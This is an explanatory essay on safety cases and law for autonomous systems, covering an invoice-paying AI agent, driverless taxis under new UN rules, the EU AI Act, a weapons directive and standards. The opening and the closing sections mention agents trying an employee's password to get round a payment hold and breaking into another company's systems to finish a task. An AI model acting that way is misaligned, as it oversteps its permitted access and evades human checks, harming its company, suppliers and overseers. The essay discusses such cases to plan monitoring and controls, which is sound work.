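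A near miss deserves the same treatment as a loss. If the agent tries an employee's password and the payment software refuses it, the company loses no money but learns that its agent looks for ways round a hold. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that three US agencies published voluntary advice in October 2026 for incidents in which highly capable agents exceed their authority without instructions. The agencies advise organisations, before restarting the agents, to confirm that their monitors, records, lists of permitted connections and shutdown mechanisms work. They also want reports of near misses, since one developer's near miss may contradict an assumption in another's safety case.

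Between such events, the company needs indicators. Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in a case to live measurements. The test results imply an error rate of about two wrong payments among the 2,800 invoices in a week. At that rate, seven or more would occur by chance in about one week in 250. If the company reopens the case whenever a week's count reaches seven, it will have a false alarm about once every five years. If the true error rate tripled, the company would reopen the case after about three weeks on average.

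Unfortunately, a wrong payment often becomes visible only when a supplier complains, perhaps a month later. The company should also watch for earlier signs:

- the number of requests to change accounts, which may rise when a thief starts work;
- the share of telephone calls in which the supplier knows nothing about the change;
- the number of invoices with unfamiliar layouts;
- the number of held payments per employee, because people in a hurry skip calls;
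- any attempt by the agent to use a tool or password that its task doesn't require.

When one of these crosses its threshold, the company can use the tree to decide how much to stop. A new version of the model invalidates the evidence on errors and manipulation, but the bank's limit still applies. If the old version is no longer available, the company could ask the bank to lower the limit to $20,000 a day, have a clerk approve everything the new version proposes, and restore unchecked payment only after repeating the tests.

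## What laws and standards require

A driverless taxi company may soon have to write a safety case before its cars can go into service in countries that apply two new UN rules. Hardly any law would require one for a program that pays a company's bills, because lawmakers have mostly dealt with products that can injure people and with decisions about individuals, such as hiring or credit.

### Which rules bind, and whom

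Government representatives adopted the UN rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, in Geneva on 24 June 2026. No. 26 has no direct effect on manufacturers because governments first have to turn it into national law. No. 185 will bind manufacturers that seek approval under it, but whether they have to use it depends on local law. The European Union, for example, treats some UN regulations as requirements and others as alternatives to its own legislation.

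The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law for "high-risk" systems, but its duties relevant to systems that act without human checking do not yet apply. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, binds the US Department of Defense, which reissued it in January 2023. It affects arms makers through their contracts.

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator refers to them. Three deal directly with learned or autonomous systems: UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, and ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, from the international standards bodies. Governments have also published non-binding advice, including *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), by the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia and several partners, and Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework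 for Agentic AI* (January 2026).

| | Damaging failures | Attacks on the model | Both together | Independent review | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN driving rules | Yes | Mainly through a separate regulation, No. 155 | Not explicitly | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, by name | Partly | For some systems | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes, as enemy action | Yes | By senior officials of the department | New tests after changes |
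| UL 4600 | Yes | Requires a security plan, leaves the method to other standards | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Mostly left to the car cybersecurity standard | Partly | Through ISO 26262 | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Discussed | Discussed | No | No | Discussed |
| Guidance on agents and industrial control | Recommended | Recommended | No joint method | Not required | Recommended |

A "yes" in the table means only that someone must do the analysis. None of these texts sets a maximum failure rate for learned components, and only the weapons directive requires tests against an opponent who adapts.

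### What a car manufacturer has to show

The UN needed two regulations because its members approve cars in two ways. In Europe and Japan, an authority approves a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, while in the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty for countries that recognise each other's approvals, and No. 26 to a 1998 treaty that also suits self-certification. The technical requirements are the same, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, which sells security software for cars.

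*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the requirements based on the draft of No. 26. A manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for controlling safety during development, production and use. People inside and outside the company must audit this system at intervals. The manufacturer then writes a safety case, arguing that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk in its stated operating conditions. Those conditions must cover the area, the types of road, the weather, the light and the behaviour of other road users.

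The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests if they doubt it. *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects and summarises UN vehicle documents, lists a late proposal to amend the text. The proposal would require manufacturers to record what each simulator covers and its limits, and to describe how the system responds to failures, for instance by falling back to a simpler mode or relying on a second, different system.

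The requirements for the driving itself are qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. How strict this is depends largely on what counts as a cause. For example, if a taxi brakes for no reason and a motorcyclist runs into the back of it, both have contributed to the collision. SAE International has proposed guidance under which the manufacturer would analyse the root cause of every collision during its road tests or the authority's checks. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show what it had changed before the authority approved the car.

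The text also forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. An explanation proposed by the United Kingdom excludes ordinary behaviour such as slowing for a traffic light, even though other drivers have to adapt to it. Hundreds of taxis waiting at dark junctions, as in the San Francisco power cut, would presumably count as unreasonable disruption. The rules contain little about remote staff. In October 2026, the UK suggested first agreeing on terms for remote help and then perhaps writing requirements for what a car does when expected help doesn't come, according to documents listed on GlobalAutoRegs.

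### The competent and careful driver

The benchmark for automated driving systems in the draft global regulation is performance "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Applying it still requires someone to decide how fast such a driver reacts.

Suppose a taxi company bases its safety case on a reference driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. At 40 km/h, that driver travels 16.7 metres before braking and 10.3 metres while braking, or 27 metres in total. A rival's reference driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and stops in 18.6 metres. A taxi travelling at the same speed takes one second to react, so it needs 21.4 metres to stop and hits a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. The first company's benchmark would class the collision as unavoidable, even though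 a careful driver would have prevented it by the rival's benchmark.

Proposed guidance, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, lets the manufacturer choose the benchmark for the system. It may use a model of a driver, data on real drivers, a list of expected behaviours or a combination of these, and the guidance ranks no approach above another. The manufacturer has to explain how it arrived at the benchmark and take account of differences between countries. The authority will therefore see the 1.5-second figure, but will have to find its own reasons if it wants to reject it.

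For cars that may hand control back to a person, the rules also describe when that person is ready, or "suitably engaged". The adopted wording relies partly on where the person is looking. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to add that the person must be in a position to operate the controls and must have responded appropriately to the handover. This would be an improvement, because a driver can look at the road and not know what the car is about to do. Testing the response comes closer to measuring whether the person can prevent harm.

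### Reporting in service

After a car goes on sale, its manufacturer must monitor it, investigate events that matter for safety, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise the hazard analysis. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes this continuous monitoring as central to the rules. The car must also carry a recorder whose data outsiders can retrieve in a standard format.

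The European Commission has looked for indicators that would show danger before anyone is hurt. It used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary people's driving. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, which means that a randomly chosen crash ranks as more dangerous by this measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The time left before a collision at current speeds had an AUC of 0.832.

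These are good scores for such simple measures, but crashes are rare. If one trip in 10,000 ended in a crash, an indicator that flagged just 1% of the safe trips would raise about 100 false alarms for each crash. It is therefore better for comparing two software versions over many trips than for deciding which trip to investigate. The data also came from human drivers. A driverless taxi that keeps a generous distance from cars but fails to detect people carrying mattresses would score very well on both measures.

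Manufacturers and authorities also have to agree on when a recurring problem is serious enough to act on. SAE International proposed that a weakness count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity within the declared operating conditions shows that it is one. That is sensible for a car that occasionally brakes too hard. But for a detector that misses wheelchair users, the result depends on whether the manufacturer calculates the frequency of misses among all pedestrians or only among wheelchair users. The summary of the draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs mentions thresholds for critical occurrences, but thresholds for single events won't settle which group to use.

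### Attacks on the car and attacks on the model

A separate regulation, UN No. 155, covers cybersecurity and has applied to new types of car in the European Union since July 2022. Manufacturers must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, test their protective measures, watch for attacks on cars already sold and report to the authority at least once a year. AUTOCRYPT describes the driving rules as consistent with this regulation and with No. 156, on software updates. The company sells products for complying with both, but it is plausible that the driving rules leave these subjects to the two regulations, since there was little reason to repeat the same duties.

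The rules, as Sidley and AUTOCRYPT summarise them, do not require anyone to check whether an attacker could cause each hazard in the safety case. No. 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and its list of threats deals mostly with servers, communication channels, updates and stored data. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign or waves a coat on a broomstick touches no component of the car, so a manufacturer could reasonably leave such attacks out of its cybersecurity file. It could also leave them out of the safety case because they are deliberate. A careful driver, too, would stop for a coat that might be a person. An authority could still ask the manufacturer about such attacks.

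### Models that keep learning

One UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, prohibits regulated safety systems from changing their own machine-learning models on the road. A car that did this would soon differ from the one the authority approved. The manufacturer may collect data from its fleet and retrain the model, but the retrained model is a new version and needs fresh verification and assessment before customers receive it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156.

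GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier text with much the same advice, that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. It is only advice, and its drafters changed its label from "resolution" to "guidance document" because they thought it was not yet mature enough. "Significantly" is hard to apply to a neural network. An ordinary update may change one braking routine and leave the rest of the program unchanged, whereas retraining may slightly alter every parameter of a detector, and no one can tell from the size of the change whether it matters.

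A harder case is a car in which one model does everything, from interpreting the camera image to choosing the steering angle. Japan raised these "end-to-end" systems with the UN experts in October 2026. They depend less on detailed maps and may cope better with unusual traffic, but their decisions are hard to explain or reproduce, and it is hard to find out why an accident happened. This last difficulty is a problem under the proposed guidance on collisions during testing, because a manufacturer that has to analyse the root cause may only be able to report that the model failed to brake and that it brakes after more training. Japan asks the experts to identify the problems before considering changes to the rules.

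### When the UN rules take effect

Reports disagree about the status of Regulation No. 185. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, and AUTOCRYPT treats them as formally adopted since June. But the United Nations (2026), the treaty's depositary, still called No. 185 a draft in its notice to governments of 30 July 2026. The regulation will be adopted only if no more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, and it would enter into force the same day, around 30 January 2027. Countries that object are not bound by it, and others may agree to it but delay applying it.

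Global Technical Regulation No. 26 took less time, and a committee established it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Establishing the regulation only starts the national procedures. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin incorporating some or all of the text, and to give written notice with its reasons if it can't.

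Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. In July 2026, NHTSA instead began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The public can comment until 31 July 2027. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day as the UN notice. It applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

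The UN experts have also written guidance to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules in the same way, without creating new duties. They sent a version to the UN's vehicle forum for discussion in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption. If both dates hold, No. 185 will be in force for some weeks before its benchmark has an agreed explanation. At least two rounds of amendments are to follow, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to a request for a new mandate on GlobalAutoRegs.

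### The EU AI Act

Articles 9, 14 and 15 of the AI Act come closest to a general law on this subject. They apply to high-risk systems in any industry and together cover accidents, human control and attacks.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand. The provider chooses the thresholds. It must also consider how its measures under different articles affect each other. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a joint analysis of accidents and attacks.

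Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They should understand its limits, be aware of automation bias and be able to disregard its output or stop it, for instance with a stop button. The Act does not require anyone to approve every output, so it does not prohibit full automation. A provider could formally comply with a supervisor who catches almost none of the errors, although the word "effectively" gives an authority some grounds to object.

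Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Unlike most binding laws, it names the attacks that researchers study: poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make a model err. Providers must take measures against these attacks "where appropriate". It does not require providers to test those measures against an attacker who knows about them, so a provider could cite a defence that stops only older attacks.

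The Act is less strict than the UN documents about systems that keep learning in service. Providers of these systems must limit feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs become its later inputs. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the original assessment do not require a new assessment.

For most systems on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside assessment.

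These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. The law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the three articles will not apply directly to either of the invented systems. Under a special provision for cars, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules. The rules relevant to the taxi company are in the EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, which already requires a safety management system, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept against traffic scenarios, checks on simulation results, and reports from cars in use. The articles don't apply to the invoice agent because it isn't a regulated product and paying suppliers is not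 on the list.

### Weapons that select their own targets

Directive 3000.09 concerns weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like Article 14, the directive does not require a person to approve each action.

The directive addresses adversaries better than any civilian rule in the table. It requires realistic tests of whether the weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. Its definition of failure covers human error, malfunctions and coding mistakes as well as cyberattacks, jamming, decoys, supply-chain tampering and unanticipated situations. Under that definition, an attack can cause a failure even if nothing broke, so engineers can't leave it to another department. The system must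 also be robust enough to keep both the probability and the consequences of failure low, and it must stop or ask the operator if it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again.

Armies have more reason than car makers to plan for an enemy, but the definition would work equally well for a self-driving taxi. The review is the weak part, because the senior officials who must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use belong to the department that wants them. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases, and some defensive systems that operators supervise are exempt.

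### What the standards add

UL 4600 covers autonomous products that work without a human driver or supervisor. Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise collision, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe tests or a pass mark. It includes long lists of things the case should consider, many of them learned from earlier mistakes. These lists partly answer the complaint that developers who write their own safety cases forget inconvenient hazards. A developer may leave out some items if an independent assessor accepts the reason. The standard also requires indicators that show, while the product is in use, whether the claims in the case still hold.

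ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends two car safety standards, ISO 26262 on faults and ISO 21448 on functional insufficiencies, to machine-learned components. It covers safety requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring on the road, and calls for an argument that the evidence is sufficient. It is a "publicly available specification", which international standards bodies can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement.

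ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report and contains no requirements at all. It is useful mainly for sorting cases. One scale describes what the AI does, from making automatic decisions inside a safety function to having no effect on safety. The other describes the technology:

- Class I: engineers can apply existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: those standards don't fully fit, but other known methods can fill the gap.
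- Class III: no known set of methods is enough.

The taxi's pedestrian detector is clearly at the top of the first scale. The taxi company and its critics would argue about whether it belongs in class II or class III, and the report can't settle that. The invoice agent hardly fits the scheme, because the harm it can do is mostly financial.

### Advice on agents and on industrial control

The agencies' guidance on operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power stations, advises operators to consider first whether they need AI. If they use it, a person should remain responsible, the plant should be able to fail safely, and staff should keep the skills to run the plant by hand. The agencies strongly discourage letting a language model make safety decisions. Their position is clearer than that of most binding laws, perhaps because the guidance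 does not have to be enforced.

Singapore's framework applies more directly to the invoice agent. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and data to what its task needs, giving it its own identity so that its actions can be traced, and requiring human approval at significant points, such as before a payment or another irreversible step. It also warns about automation bias and recommends testing the whole agent before release and monitoring it afterwards. A company that followed all this would probably not let its agent send payments to changed accounts without a human check, but it would still have to decide how many test attacks are enough. The American advice of October 2026 on agents that exceed their authority covers what to do after an incident, but it too is voluntary.

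### Prescribed tests or the manufacturer's argument

Regulators have traditionally told car makers what to test and what result they need, and American law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. In a session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the new UN rules instead rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

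The argument for prescribed tests is that they are the same for everybody and leave little room for persuasion. A small authority can check whether a car stopped before hitting a dummy, but it may not have anyone who can find the flaw in a 2,000-page argument written by the manufacturer's best engineers. In its comments on a draft of the EU's vehicle rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to relying on an audit alone to verify that a car obeys a second country's traffic rules. It wants tests on that country's roads and a physical check that the car detects when it crosses the border. It also said the draft lacked an assessment of whether the car anticipates danger.

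A learned system can pass a published test without being safe, because its developers can train it on that test. Fixed tests also include too few scenarios to establish a low failure rate. If a car passes 50 different scenarios, its failure rate across similar ones could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. A detailed rule can also require the wrong thing. China's standard requires an automated car that is abandoning its trip to aim to stop at the roadside, or within its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. This is usually right, but the Cruise taxi was heading for the roadside when it dragged a woman along, and it had no severe failure in the ordinary sense. The standard also requires the car to minimise safety risks, so a court might not excuse such a pullover, but a developer following the more specific instruction could easily build a car that repeats it.

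The UN rules leave room for a compromise through confirmatory testing, in which the authority reads the safety case and then picks scenarios, inside or outside the operating conditions, to test its claims. If the taxi company's case claims that the car handles 400 scenarios but is wrong about 20 of them, an assessor who tries 30 at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one false claim. If the case is wrong about only four, the chance is 27%. A random spot check is therefore much less likely to expose a few dangerous gaps in a careful manufacturer's case than the many errors in a careless one's. Choosing scenarios where the argument looks weak should improve the odds, but that again requires an assessor who understands the argument.

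The value of the compromise will depend on details that are still undecided. The European Commission proposed removing statistical methods for choosing sample sizes from the guidance on testing a car's fallback, and asking manufacturers to justify their number of scenarios instead. Elsewhere it encourages manufacturers to show such calculations. Asking for them in both places would have been better. A manufacturer that tested its fallback 20 times could offer a justification for those 20 tests, but the upper bound on the failure rate would still be at least about 14%.

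Tests of the car also provide little information about whether its owner can use it properly. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, pointed out in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a car's ability to drive does not show that ordinary people will know how to use it, and that responsibility should not shift to the user while the system is driving.

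### The agent that nobody has to analyse

Several laws are relevant to the invoice company's agent, but none requires the analysis described here. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially for systemic risks, a category meant for large-scale harm rather than a single stolen payment. If the agent answers suppliers' e-mails, the Act may also require that the suppliers be told they are dealing with a machine. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a cybersecurity assessment for software products, but a company that assembles an agent for its own use sells no product. That law also doesn't cover mistakes the agent makes without being attacked.

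The supplier tests the model and the bank secures the transfer, but nobody is responsible for the step in between, where an agent turns an e-mail into a payment order. This gap matters more as agents take on more tasks. An agent that orders chemicals or schedules maintenance in a factory can contribute to an injury, yet it may count as office software because it doesn't control any machines itself.

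The law mostly offers compensation afterwards to those harmed by an agent they did not choose. These include suppliers whose bank details leak and companies whose systems an agent breaks into while trying to finish its task, as happened to Hugging Face. Where the money at risk is the company's own, one could argue that the law is right to leave its protection to the company, which has every reason to protect it.

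For a company listed in the United States, the closest thing to a binding duty may be the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting law from 2002. It requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting, including controls to prevent or promptly detect unauthorised payments. An auditor who asks who can change a supplier's bank account and who can release the money may be the first outsider to notice that the agent can do both. But the auditor looks for losses large enough to distort the accounts, and a theft of $40,000 from a big company would be far too small to do that.
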